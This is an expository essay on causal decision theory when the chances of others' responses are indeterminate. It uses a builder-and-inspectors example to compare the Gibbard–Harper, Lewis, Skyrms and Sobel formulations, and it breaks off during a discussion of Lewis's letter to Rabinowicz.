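# Causal decision theory when the chances of others' responses are indeterminate

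## Deciding by what someone else would do

According to causal decision theory, a rational person should judge an act by what it would bring about and give no weight to what it merely indicates. Philosophers developed the theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely in answer to a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969.

The outcome of an act often depends on how someone else would respond to it. An employee deciding whether to ask for a raise, for example, needs some view of what her manager would do. Usually there is a fact about how the other person would respond, or at least about how likely each response would be, even if the person deciding does not know it. But in some cases there may be no fact about either. Causal decision theorists disagree about whether such cases arise and about what a person facing one should do. Their disagreement draws on probability theory and the logic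 of "if".

### Credence, chance and expected value

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of probability. A credence, written P, is a person's degree of belief in something. A chance, written Ch, is an objective probability that does not depend on what anyone believes, such as the chance that a particular tritium atom will decay within a year. Chances can change over time. Someone who enters a labyrinth at eleven and tosses a coin at every fork might have a 42% chance of reaching the centre by noon. By half past eleven, after several bad turns, that chance might have fallen to 26%.

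The labyrinth comes from David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980). The same paper contains the standard account of how credence and chance fit together, which Lewis called the Principal Principle. It says that someone who is sure that an event has a certain chance should believe in the event to exactly that degree. Suppose a coin has landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but a gambler remains sure that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%. Her credence in heads should stay at 50%, because the earlier tosses are relevant to the next one only as evidence about its chance. The principle does not apply if she has testimony from a reliable witness who has already seen the coin land, because that testimony bears directly on the outcome. Lewis called such evidence inadmissible. He later replaced the principle with a variant, as *Three Proposals Regarding a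 Theory of Chance* notes, but the difference does not affect the cases below.

The principle also covers people who do not know the chance. Lewis imagined someone with a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, a credence of 22% that it is 35%, and a credence of 51% that it is 80%. Her credence in heads should be the average of the three chances, weighted by how far she believes in each:

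0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62

This calculation works because one of the three hypotheses is true and she merely does not know which.

Decision theorists work out the expected value of an act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability if the person does the act, and adding up the results. The condition "if the person does the act" is essential. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. He mistakenly treats passing as equally probable whether he studies or not.

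### Newcomb's problem

The phrase "the probability of an outcome if the person does the act" is less clear. It could mean the ordinary conditional credence P(outcome | act), which is the credence in both together divided by the credence in the act. This gives the right answer for the student, but many philosophers think it gives the wrong one in Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick published.

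An agent knows that a transparent box contains $1,000 and that an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone or take both. She also knows that a highly reliable predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone.

Suppose the predictor is right nine times out of ten, whichever choice people make. An agent who uses conditional credences calculates that taking one box is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, while taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. According to evidential decision theory, she should therefore take one box, because a person should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out.

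Causal decision theorists reply that the choice cannot affect what is already in the box. Let p be the agent's credence that the million is there. Taking the opaque box alone is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. *Causal decision theory* (Lewis 1988, first published in 1981) objects that the evidential theory commends "an irrational policy of managing the news" about matters outside the agent's control. Evidential theorists point out that people who take one box tend to get rich. Causal theorists usually respond that the predictor has arranged to reward irrationality, and that even the people who got the million would have got $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

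Nozick found that the people he asked about Newcomb's problem split almost evenly, with each half thinking the other was "just being silly" (quoted in the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*). Professional philosophers remain divided. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results* for 2020, 39% of the 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and another 31% gave some other answer.

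Although the predictor is fictional, real decisions have the same structure whenever an act and an outcome share a cause. For example, one underlying condition might cause both a habit and a disease. Giving up the habit would then be evidence that a person is less likely to get the disease, but would not help prevent it.

Elstein and Williams (2014), in *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, explain evidential and causal decision theory in terms of two ways of supposing something. Almost everyone accepts "if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did", because we know that Kennedy was shot and treat Oswald's innocence as new evidence. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, someone else would have" is doubtful, because here we set aside our knowledge of the shooting and consider how events would have gone without Oswald. Evidential decision theorists suppose an act in the first way, and causal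 decision theorists in the second.

### Counterfactuals and closest worlds

Sentences like the second are called counterfactuals, though A need not be false in "If A were true, B would be true." This is written A □→ B. On the most popular account, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed around 1970, a counterfactual is true when B holds in all of the closest worlds where A holds. A world is a complete way things might have been, and the closest worlds are those that differ least from the actual world, apart from what it takes to make A true.

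Which worlds "differ least" from ours depends on which kinds of difference count most. Suppose President Nixon had pressed a button to launch nuclear missiles. It seems true that there would have been a war, yet a world in which the wiring failed and nothing else happened looks much more like ours than a world in ruins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) describes how Lewis responded to this objection, which is due to Kit Fine, by ranking the kinds of difference. Large violations of the laws of nature count most, followed by departures from the actual course of history, then small violations of law. Rough resemblance afterwards counts for little or nothing. A wiring failure would require an extra small violation of law and would secure only rough resemblance, so the worlds with a war are closer. Lewis granted that closeness remains vague, and thought this a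 merit because counterfactuals are vague too.

How we read counterfactuals also matters for decisions. If Newcomb's predictor is perfect, someone who has taken both boxes and found only the $1,000 might say, "If I had taken one box, the predictor would have foreseen it, and I would be a millionaire." She might also say, "If I had taken one box, it would still have been empty, and I would have nothing." Gallow observes in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that many people can hear either sentence as true. Causal decision theorists need the second reading, which holds fixed everything except the choice and whatever the choice influences.

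At least on Lewis's version of the account, several worlds can be equally close, and what happens in them may differ. Take a fair coin that nobody ever tosses. In some of the closest worlds where somebody does toss it, it lands heads, and in others it lands tails. So it is neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. Philosophers call such a matter indeterminate, meaning that no fact settles it. But in all of those worlds, the chance of heads just before the coin landed was 0.5. So "If someone had tossed it, the chance of heads would have been 0.5" is true, and anyone thinking of betting on the toss can use that chance to decide.

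### The builder and the two inspectors

The coin is an easy case because the chance is the same in all the closest worlds. In other cases it can differ between them. For example, suppose a builder has an approved plan worth 50 to her. She could withdraw it and submit a better one, worth 100 if the building inspector approves it and 0 if the inspector rejects it. The office has two inspectors. The strict one rejects such plans with chance 0.8, and the lenient one with chance 0.3.

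If the new plan would go to the strict inspector, submitting it is worth 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0 = 20, and the builder should keep what she has. If it would go to the lenient inspector, submitting is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, and she should submit. In general, submitting is worth 100 × (1 − r), where r is the chance of rejection. This equals 50 when r is 0.5. The two inspectors fall on opposite sides of this break-even point, so what she should do depends on which one would receive the plan.

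Which inspector would get the plan depends on trivial details of how it arrives, such as the exact minute it reaches the counter and what else is in the tray. The builder controls only whether she submits it. Her submission could happen in countless slightly different ways, some of which would send the plan to the strict inspector and some to the lenient one. Suppose that nothing about the builder, the office or the morning's traffic settles which of these ways it would happen. Suppose also that the details have no chances of their own, since no lottery or other random process produces them.

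In some of the closest worlds where the builder submits the plan, then, the chance of rejection is 0.8, and in others it is 0.3. So it is not true that if she submitted, the chance would be 0.8, nor is it true that it would be 0.3. If she does submit, one of the inspectors will open the plan, and afterwards anybody can say which. But when she is choosing, she has no information about which inspector it would be, not even the odds.

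Elstein and Williams discuss a similar case in a footnote, in which a prisoner is deciding whether to adopt a plan to escape on some unspecified day, and the chance of success differs from day to day. They allow that it may be indeterminate which chance of success is relevant to the decision. They tentatively suggest averaging over the different ways of carrying out the plan, weighting each by its own chance of happening. This would help if the prisoner's possible escape days had chances, but it does not help the builder, because the ways her plan might arrive have none.

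### Uncertainty and indeterminacy

It is easy to mistake the builder's difficulty for ordinary ignorance. Two variations on the story show why it is something else.

Suppose first that the office assigns plans by a public lottery, which sends 40% of them to the strict inspector. The chance of rejection is then 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. The builder does not know whether her plan will be rejected, but she knows the chance, so her credence in rejection should be 0.5. At that credence, her two options are equally good.

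Now suppose instead that a clerk drew up a rota yesterday, and the builder has not seen it. The chance of rejection is 0.8 if the rota has the strict inspector on duty and 0.3 otherwise. She does not know which chance is the actual one, though she could find out by telephoning the clerk. She can handle this uncertainty in the same way as the person in Lewis's example, who did not know the bias of the coin. If q is her credence that the strict inspector is on duty, submitting is worth 20 × q + 70 × (1 − q), and she should submit if q is below 0.4.

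In the original story, even a friend who knew every fact about the office could not tell her which inspector would get the plan, because there is no such fact. The chance of rejection is unsettled, and no investigation before she decides would settle it.

The builder has no basis for treating the two inspectors as equally likely. Equal weights would make submitting worth 45, and she would keep the old plan. But a weight of 0.3 on the strict inspector would make submitting worth 55, and nothing in the story favours 0.5 over 0.3. It is also unclear what these weights would be credences about, whereas in the rota case they were credences about a fact. If both statements about the chance are false, and she knows it, her credence in each should be zero and there is nothing to average. Some philosophers would say that the statements are unsettled, not false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy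 entry on counterfactuals reports a view of this kind from Kocurek, who holds that most ordinary counterfactuals are unsettled, and it notes a parallel with claims about an open future. That may be a better description of the builder's position, but she would still have no number to use as a weight.

Whether chances can be missing in this way is disputed, and several rules have been proposed for choosing when they are. The dispute matters because, according to Gallow, versions of causal decision theory differ mainly in what they take to be settled. The earliest versions take the outcome each act would have to be settled, later ones only the chances of the outcomes, and some not even those. All of them start from the idea that opens Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981), that someone weighing a major decision should ask of each act what would happen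 if she did it. If the builder asks this about keeping the old plan, the answer is 50. If she asks it about submitting the new one, she gets 20 in some of the closest worlds and 70 in others, and nothing favors either answer. It is then unclear whether she can still decide by asking what would happen.

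## From settled outcomes to settled chances, 1968 to 1981

### Weighing outcomes by what would happen

The first causal decision theorists took the question of what would happen quite literally. In 1968 Stalnaker published an account of counterfactuals on which A □→ B is true when B holds in the one closest world where A holds. Four years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he suggested in a letter to Lewis that credences in such conditionals could resolve Newcomb's problem. Gibbard and Harper worked the idea out and made it public in 1978. On their rule, which Gallow labels U1, a person should choose the act A with the highest value of

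U1(A) = Σ P(A □→ O) × V(O)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes O. V(O) measures how much she values O, and P(A □→ O) is her credence that O would come about if she did A.

The rule differs from evidential decision theory only in its weights. In Newcomb's problem the predictor has already acted, so an agent should have the same credence in "If I took one box, the predictor would have expected me to take one" and "If I took both boxes, the predictor would have expected me to take one." Each should equal her credence that the predictor did expect her to take one. The million then has the same weight in both calculations, and U1 recommends taking both boxes.

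For a more ordinary case, suppose that the builder's two inspectors are completely predictable. The strict one rejects every plan like hers, and the lenient one approves every such plan. Yesterday's rota settles which of them is on duty, and her credence that it is the strict one is 0.4. Her credence that she would get approval if she submitted the new plan is therefore 0.6, and her credence that she would get a rejection is 0.4:

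U1(submit) = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

U1(keep) = 1 × 50 = 50

She should submit. The weights on approval and rejection add up to 1 because exactly one of the two conditionals is true, whichever inspector is on duty. Gallow calls the general assumption counterfactual determinacy. It holds if, for every act and every way the world might be, there is a particular outcome that the act would have.

### Conditional excluded middle

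Stalnaker's original account of counterfactuals guarantees this. If there is a single closest world where A holds, then B is either true or false in that world, so either A □→ B is true or A □→ not-B is. The principle that one or the other always holds is called conditional excluded middle.

In a 1973 essay reprinted in *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis objected that the guarantee rests on a "thoroughly implausible" assumption, that no two worlds ever tie for closest. His example supposes that the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian, had been compatriots. In one candidate for the closest world both men are French, and in another both are Italian. Some fact might make one of these worlds closer (for all Lewis knew, Verdi had narrowly escaped settling in France), but we cannot count on that. If the two worlds tie, there is no closest world, and on Stalnaker's account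 any conditional with that antecedent would be true, including "If Bizet and Verdi had been compatriots, they would have been Ukrainian."

Lewis's own account requires all of the closest worlds to agree. On that account, it is false that the two composers would have been French and also false that they would not have been, so conditional excluded middle fails. It is still true that they would have been either French or Italian.

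Lewis conceded that English usage gives Stalnaker some support. To deny that the composers would have been French, we naturally say that they would not have been French, but on Lewis's account that is false too. We have trouble negating a whole conditional, which is odd on Lewis's account but not on Stalnaker's, where denying the conditional is equivalent to negating its second half.

Lewis described a compromise in the same essay, and Stalnaker defended it in 1980. It uses supervaluation, a technique that Bas van Fraassen developed. When several worlds tie, we arbitrarily pick one and treat it as the closest. A statement is determinately true if it is true whichever world we pick, determinately false if it is false whichever we pick, and otherwise neither. "They would have been French" is true if we pick the French world, and "they would not have been French" is true if we pick the Italian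 one. So the disjunction is determinately true, although neither half is determinately true on its own. Stalnaker could therefore keep conditional excluded middle and still admit ties.

Lewis was not satisfied, because of the word "might". We seem to deny "If I had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads" by saying "If I had tossed it, it might not have landed heads." If that is right, conditional excluded middle makes "would" and "might" conditionals equivalent, at least when the supposition is possible. They plainly are not equivalent, so Stalnaker needed another account of "might", and Lewis did not think he could easily find one.

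The argument depends on the claim that the two sentences contradict each other, and there is a reason to doubt that claim. If someone asks how likely it is that an untossed fair coin would have landed heads if tossed, we naturally answer "one half". Yet we are certain that it might not have landed heads. If the two sentences contradicted each other, that certainty would require us to answer "zero".

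Even if Stalnaker were right, however, that would not be enough for decision theory. Gallow points out that someone who accepts the compromise can hold that the disjunction is necessarily true while neither half is possibly true. U1 needs a weight for each half. Being certain of the disjunction fixes the sum of the two weights, but nothing so far determines how to divide it between them.

Cantwell (2012), in *Conditionals in Causal Decision Theory*, thinks chances can supply the division. Lewis had held that in a chancy world "If the coin is flipped, it will land heads" is determinately false. Cantwell replies that if the coin is heavily biased towards heads, a person might offer the conditional as a guess, be fairly confident of it, and turn out to be right when the coin lands, even though it was not determinately true when she spoke. On this view her confidence can match the bias. That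 would rescue U1 for coins, but not for the original inspector case, where no chance is available to guide the builder's confidence.

### What happens to U1 when no outcome is settled

Suppose, then, that Lewis is right about the coin. Gallow uses a simple bet to show what goes wrong. Someone is about to flip a coin and offers to sell you, for $100, a ticket that pays $1 if it lands heads. If you buy the ticket you will lose either $99 or $100, so it is a terrible bet. But suppose it is indeterminate which of the two you would lose, and that both "If you bought it, you would lose $99" and "If you bought it, you would lose $100" are therefore false in every possible world. If you know this, your credence in each should be zero:

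U1(buy) = 0 × (−99) + 0 × (−100) = 0

Declining the bet also has a value of 0. So U1 permits you to pay $100 for a ticket that could never be worth more than $1.

In the inspector case, the rule can err in either direction, rather than only being too generous to bad bets. If we treat the builder's situation as Gallow treats the bet, she has zero credence in both "If I submitted the plan, I would get approval" and "If I submitted it, I would get a rejection." Submitting then has a U1 value of 0 × 100 + 0 × 0 = 0, and keeping the approved plan has a value of 50, so the rule favours keeping it.

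Now subtract 60 from every payoff. This should make no difference. Utilities have no natural zero, any more than temperatures do. In describing Lewis's theory, Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, notes that the numbers represent a person's desires only up to the choice of a unit and a zero point. The builder wants exactly the same things as before, and to the same degree. But the recommendation changes:

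| | Keep the old plan | Submit, approval | Submit, rejection | U1(keep) | U1(submit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 50 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 subtracted | −10 | 40 | −60 | −10 | 0 |

On the new scale U1 favours submitting, so its recommendation depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. This happens because the weights for submitting no longer add up to 1. Subtracting 60 from every payoff lowers an act's value by 60 times the sum of its weights. For keeping the old plan that sum is 1, so its value falls from 50 to −10. For submitting the sum is 0, so its value stays the same.

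The result can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. Suppose a stranger offers you $10 to let him toss a coin, and will pay however it lands. If we list the outcomes as "heads and $10" and "tails and $10", each has a weight of zero, and accepting is worth nothing. If we list the single outcome "$10", it has a weight of 1, because you would get $10 in all of the closest worlds, and accepting is worth 10. The lists differ only in whether they mention how the coin lands, which you don't care about. Cantwell traces the problem to Lewis's account of the conditional, on which A □→ (B or C) can be true while A □→ B and A □→ C are both false. He writes that a decision theory built on this account would be "intolerably sensitive" to such choices of description.

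The problem also arises when one outcome is much more likely than the other. Suppose a known inspector would have a 0.999 chance of approving the builder's plan. There is still a small chance of rejection, so on Lewis's view it is not true that she would get approval. U1 therefore gives approval a weight of zero, just as it would if the chance were 0.001.

### Skyrms and Lewis use chances instead

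Two philosophers responded by weighing outcomes according to their chances. In the case of the bet, it is false that you would win if you bought the ticket, and also false that you would lose. But it is true that you would have a 50% chance of winning, and knowing that is enough to turn the bet down.

Brian Skyrms published his version in 1980. He divided the world into factors that a person's act may influence and factors that it cannot, and let each K be a full specification of the factors she cannot influence. In the formula below, each C is a possible way for the factors she may influence to turn out:

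U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | A and K) × V(C and A and K)]

The inner sum, in square brackets, is what the act is worth if K is true. The outer sum averages these values, weighted by the agent's credence in each K. Skyrms assumed that K and the act together fix the chances of what follows. If the agent's evidence is only about the past and present, the Principal Principle then requires her credences P(C | A and K) to match those chances.

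In the bet, the coin's fairness is a factor outside your influence. Given that the coin is fair, buying the ticket is worth 0.5 × (−99) + 0.5 × (−100) = −99.5, so you should decline. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are also outside the agent's influence, so each K specifies them, and the rule recommends taking both boxes.

Skyrms's formula contains no counterfactuals. He wanted to "avoid unanalyzed counterfactual machinery as much as possible" (quoted in Gallow), partly because he found counterfactuals ambiguous. But he offered his own analysis of them in terms of chance, and said that with this analysis he could accept both Gibbard and Harper's theory and Lewis's.

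Lewis's version appeared in 1981. Where Skyrms began with factors outside the person's control, Lewis began with what depends on what. A dependency hypothesis, as Rabinowicz quotes the definition, is "a maximally specific proposition" about how the things a person cares about "do and do not depend causally on his present actions". Exactly one such hypothesis is true in any world, though she will usually not know which. Lewis's rule is to choose the act with the highest value of

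U2(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

Each K is now a dependency hypothesis, and V(A and K) is the value she expects if she does A and K is true. To calculate it, she averages the values of all the worlds where A and K hold, weighting each value by her credence in that world given A and K.

The weights P(K) are her credences in the hypotheses before she supposes that she does one thing or another. This makes the theory causal. Taking one box may be good evidence that the million is there, but that evidence does not affect U2. It bears on which K is true, and U2 is calculated by evaluating each act under each K separately and giving that K the same weight for every act.

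The rule also requires a person to have some credence that A and K will both hold. Otherwise V(A and K) is undefined, because it is an average based on conditional credences that are themselves undefined. Someone certain that Newcomb's predictor never errs, for example, would have zero credence in taking one box and finding it empty. Lewis answered that a rational person is never so certain of anything. Her credence in the combination could be tiny, but "very, very small denominators do not make utilities go undefined".

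So far, the definition of a dependency hypothesis leaves open what form the hypothesis takes. Lewis added an answer, which he called his subsidiary thesis. He proposed that each dependency hypothesis is a list of counterfactuals, one for each available act, and that each counterfactual gives the chances that would obtain if the person did that act. With two acts, A and B, a hypothesis has the form

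(A □→ the chances are such-and-such) and (B □→ the chances are so-and-so)

Lewis called such a list a probabilistic full pattern. The chances concern events distinct from the act, and the description of those events must cover everything that matters to the person.

### The builder's choice with settled chances

In the version of the inspector case where the clerk has drawn up a rota, there are two dependency hypotheses. Both include the statement that if she kept the old plan, she would be certain to have something worth 50. They differ about submitting:

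- K-strict: if she submitted the new plan, the chance of rejection would be 0.8.
- K-lenient: if she submitted the new plan, the chance of rejection would be 0.3.

Suppose her credence is split evenly between them. Given K-strict, submitting is worth 20, and given K-lenient it is worth 70. So

U2(submit) = 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 70 = 45

U2(keep) = 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 50

She should keep the old plan. If we subtract 60 from every payoff, submitting is worth 0.5 × (−40) + 0.5 × 10 = −15 and keeping is worth −10. The ranking stays the same because her credences in the two hypotheses add up to 1, and so do the chances within each hypothesis.

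Skyrms's rule gives the same answers here, with "the strict inspector is on duty" and "the lenient inspector is on duty" in place of the two lists of counterfactuals. Skyrms might want the hypotheses to specify other things the builder can't influence, such as the weather, but this wouldn't change the answers. For example, we could divide the strict-inspector hypothesis, which has a credence of 0.5, into a rainy version with a credence of 0.2 and a dry version with a credence of 0.3. If rain has no effect on the chance of rejection, submitting is worth 20 in both, and 0.2 × 20 + 0.3 × 20 equals 0.5 × 20. Gallow proves that, in general, dividing the hypotheses more finely leaves U2 unchanged as long as each hypothesis, together with each act, fixes the chances, and the person's credences match those chances.

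U2 can also agree with U1, as it does in the earlier case of the predictable inspectors, one of whom always rejects and one of whom always approves. The hypotheses are now that submitting would be certain to bring rejection and that it would be certain to bring approval. With credences of 0.4 and 0.6, U2(submit) is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 100 = 60, the same value that U1 gave.

Gallow shows that U1 and U2 always agree if, for every act, some complete description of what follows would have a chance of 1. The person's credence that an act would lead to an outcome is then the sum of her credences in the dependency hypotheses on which it would. U1 therefore adds up the same terms as U2, but groups them by outcome first. The proof assumes that "O would happen" is equivalent to "the chance of O would be 1", and that each outcome includes the act and everything else the person cares about.

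When the chances lie between 0 and 1, the two rules give different values. With the real inspectors and the rota, submitting is worth 0 under U1 and 45 under U2. With the inspector who approves 99.9% of the time, it is still worth 0 under U1 but 99.9 under U2. Lewis's rule therefore covers every case that Gibbard and Harper's does, and handles chancy outcomes as well.

### When the chance is unsettled too

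In the original inspector case there is no rota, and the chance of rejection differs among the closest worlds where the builder submits the plan. By Lewis's own account of conditionals, K-strict is therefore false, because the chance is not 0.8 in all of those worlds. K-lenient is false for the same reason. Any list that gives another figure, such as 0.55, is also false, since the chance is not 0.55 in any of them.

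If the dependency hypotheses are exactly these lists, none of them is true. A builder who knows her situation has no credence to give to any K, so U2 has nothing to add up. In one respect this is worse than the result for U1, which considers each act separately and so put the right value on keeping the old plan. Each of Lewis's hypotheses covers all the available acts, and a list with one false entry is false as a whole. Because the consequences of submitting are unsettled, U2 therefore assigns no value even to keeping the old plan, which everybody agrees is worth 50.

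Lewis could have given up the subsidiary thesis and kept the rule. His general definition of a dependency hypothesis does not mention chances, and it seems to allow a hypothesis on which the chance of rejection, if the builder submitted, would be unsettled. She could be sure of that hypothesis, and U2(submit) would then be 100 times her credence in approval, given that she submits and that the hypothesis is true. Keeping the old plan would again be worth 50. But a dependency hypothesis was supposed to supply the chance that guides her credence about the outcome. This one supplies none, so she would need some other basis for that credence.

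Lewis knew he was assuming that the lists capture all the dependency hypotheses. In passages that Gallow quotes, he wrote that he did so "not without misgivings", and that it meant "accepting a special case of Conditional Excluded Middle". The special case applies the principle to chances: either the chance of rejection would be 0.8 if the builder submitted, or it would not be 0.8 if the builder submitted. Lewis needed the principle here even though he had rejected it for the nationality of composers and the fall of coins. Gallow takes this to be the source of the misgivings, although Lewis did not explain them clearly. Lewis proposed the subsidiary thesis "much more tentatively" than his main thesis, which was that people should maximise U2.

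Cantwell is more critical of Lewis. Lewis's theory of conditionals allows the chance of an outcome to be 0.4 in one of the closest worlds and 0.5 in another. Unless there is some reason to rule this out, Cantwell suspects that Lewis was in effect assuming that there is always just one closest world, which is the same assumption Lewis had criticised Stalnaker for making.

Strictly, Lewis assumed less than that. Several worlds can tie for closest while the chances are the same in all of them, as with the coin that nobody tosses. He might have thought this was normal. In the introduction to *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, he wrote that chances at a given moment surely depend on how things are at that moment, and perhaps on how they were before. The worlds where the coin lands heads and the worlds where it lands tails can share their whole history up to the toss. If they also share their laws,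 the chance of heads just before the coin lands should be the same in all of them.

But ties can also arise earlier, from the different ways in which an act might come about. The worlds where the builder's plan reaches the strict inspector have different histories from those where it reaches the lenient one, even before either inspector opens it, so there is no reason to expect the chances to be the same. Lewis's own example from 1973 is of this kind. Suppose France had held a lottery for its citizens. Verdi has some chance of winning in the world where he and Bizet are both French, and none in the world where both are Italian. If those two worlds really do tie, there is no particular chance of winning that Verdi would have had if he and Bizet had been compatriots.

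Lewis knew of a rival theory, Howard Sobel's, that might not need the assumption that every world has a probabilistic full pattern. It relied on the tendencies that various outcomes would have if a person acted. Lewis thought the differences between Sobel's theory and his own hardly mattered as long as the assumption held. He wrote that if it ever had to be retracted, the theories would diverge and causal decision theorists might have to choose one, but he put off that choice until then.

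## Sobel, Rabinowicz and Lewis on conditional tendencies, 1978 to 2009

Howard Sobel set out his theory in *Probability, Chance and Choice*, an unpublished book manuscript written in 1978 and revised in 1980. Lewis knew the manuscript and concluded that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Armendt, who counted Sobel's theory as one of four versions of causal decision theory, agreed that the versions were alike in spirit but thought their differences philosophically significant.

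Wlodek Rabinowicz, then a young admirer of both men, also found Lewis's attitude too ecumenical. In 1982 he published a comparison of the two theories and sent it to Lewis, who answered with a three-page letter. Rabinowicz wrote back with thirteen pages and got no reply. He forgot the exchange until Lewis's widow Stephanie sent him a scan of it. In 2009 he published the main passages, along with a proposal that grew out of them.

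### Imaging functions

Both theories follow a common pattern. Take a world v and an act A, which the agent may or may not do in v. An imaging function takes v and A and returns a probability distribution over worlds, in which only worlds where she does A get any probability. Write I(v,A)(w) for the probability that it gives to the world w. Roughly, this is how likely w would be if she did A, given that things are as they are in v. The general rule is to choose the act with the highest value of

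U(A) = Σ P(v) × [Σ I(v,A)(w) × V(w)]

The outer sum runs over the worlds v that might be actual, weighted by the agent's credence in each. The inner sum, in square brackets, runs over the worlds w that A might lead to from v.

In the version of the story with a rota, let v be a world where the strict inspector is on duty and the builder keeps her old plan. To evaluate submitting the new plan, the imaging function moves all of the probability to worlds where she submits it, with 0.8 going to worlds where the inspector rejects it and 0.2 to worlds where the inspector approves it. The inner sum is 20, or 70 if the lenient inspector is on duty in v. Lewis's rule used the same values, so the advice is the same.

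Different imaging functions give different decision theories. We get Lewis's theory if I(v,A)(w) is the agent's conditional credence P(w | A and Kv), where Kv is the dependency hypothesis true in v. Sobel used chances instead of credences. His function, T(v,A)(w), gives the tendency in v towards w if the agent did A. The inner sum is then the utility A has in v, whatever the agent believes, and U(A) is her expectation of that utility.

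Gallow explains that Sobel read these tendencies as a kind of "might" conditional. If T gives heads a weight of 0.5, then if someone tossed the coin, it might, with a chance of 0.5, land heads. Lewis's lists instead contain conditionals such as "if someone tossed the coin, the chance of heads would be 0.5". Sobel thought the difference was not great. But Lewis's conditional is false if the chance differs among the closest worlds, whereas the form of Sobel's conditional does not rule out its being true in that case.

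### Centring

Sobel considered several conditions that tendencies might meet. To see how they differ, suppose that a fair coin lands heads or tails by pure chance. For simplicity, suppose also that someone tosses it in just two worlds, and that it lands heads in one and tails in the other.

Weak centring requires that if the agent actually does A, the actual world gets some of the weight. Suppose someone tosses the coin and it lands heads. A tendency of 0.5 towards heads meets the condition, and a tendency of zero violates it.

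Centring requires that if the agent actually does A, the actual world gets all of the weight. So if someone tosses the coin and it lands heads, its tendency to land heads if tossed was 1. If nobody tosses it, that tendency can still be 0.5.

Full determinacy requires every tendency to be 1 or 0, even for acts that nobody does. It implies, for example, that an untossed coin either would have landed heads if tossed or would have landed tails. Sobel held that A □→ B is true when the tendency towards B, given A, is 1, so full determinacy brings back conditional excluded middle.

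Sobel thought weak centring very plausible and full determinacy highly implausible. He was less sure about centring. Centring has some appeal because if someone tosses a coin, there is always a fact about how it lands, whereas if nobody tosses it, we can often say only how it might have landed. But Sobel was uneasy about treating the two cases so differently, and left the question open.

### Lewis's reduction and Rabinowicz's objections

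Lewis tried to show that Sobel's theory came to the same thing as his own. Let Sv be the proposition that the tendencies are exactly as they are in v, for every available act. Lewis suggested that Sv is simply the dependency hypothesis Kv. He also assumed that the agent's credences follow the tendencies:

T(v,A)(w) = P(w | A and Sv)

With these two assumptions, Sobel's formula becomes Lewis's. The equation is closely related to the Principal Principle. Sobel thought it had exceptions, because a person might be sure that an outcome has a tendency of 0.5 and yet have a hunch, or a revelation, that it will happen. Lewis set such cases aside as extraordinary.

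Rabinowicz raised three further objections. The first is that Sv is usually more specific than Kv, because a dependency hypothesis covers only what the agent cares about, while tendencies cover everything. Two worlds might agree about the builder's chance of approval but differ about the chance that the inspector would sign in blue ink. They would then have the same dependency hypothesis but different tendencies.

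He also objected that a tendency may exist when the matching credence does not. If no world combines A with Sv, the credence P(w | A and Sv) is undefined, yet it may still make sense to ask what the chances would be if the agent did A. Lewis's advice to give every such combination at least a tiny credence doesn't help if there are no worlds to assign that credence to.

Lewis might reply that there must be such worlds, because A would not be an option if the agent could not do it. Rabinowicz's last objection is that, if this reply is right, tendencies cannot be centred without being fully determinate. To prove this, suppose that tendencies are centred, and that in some world u the agent does A and the tendencies are the same as in v.

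1. Since she does A in u, centring gives u all the weight there: T(u,A)(u) = 1.
2. Since u and v have the same tendencies, T(v,A)(u) = 1 as well.
3. The weights in T(v,A) add up to 1, so every world other than u gets 0.

The tendencies in v, given A, are therefore all 1 or 0.

For example, suppose that an untossed coin's tendency to land heads if tossed is 0.5. If tendencies are centred, then in every world where someone tosses the coin, its tendency towards the actual result is 1, not 0.5. Nobody could toss the coin while the tendencies stayed as they are, so Lewis's formula leaves the value of tossing it undefined.

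Listwa (2018), in *The Faulty Signal Problem*, found that Lewis's rule can fail in the same way when no chances are involved. In his example, a man must press one of two buttons on a remote control that sends signals back in time and may have short-circuited. Pressing one of the buttons is incompatible with a dependency hypothesis he takes seriously, so the rule cannot evaluate that act. Lewis believed backward causation is possible, so he could not easily have dismissed the example. Listwa concludes that a causal theory needs imaging, since conditional credences treat an act as evidence even when we only want to suppose it.

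### Lewis's letter

Lewis agreed with the first objection but showed it was harmless. He distinguished practical dependency hypotheses, which cover what the agent cares about, from full ones, which cover everything. Sobel's tendency propositions correspond to the full ones. But if the builder doesn't care about the colour of the ink, adding the colour to a hypothesis makes no difference to the value of submitting the plan. Lewis could therefore have used full hypotheses throughout, and Rabinowicz conceded the point.

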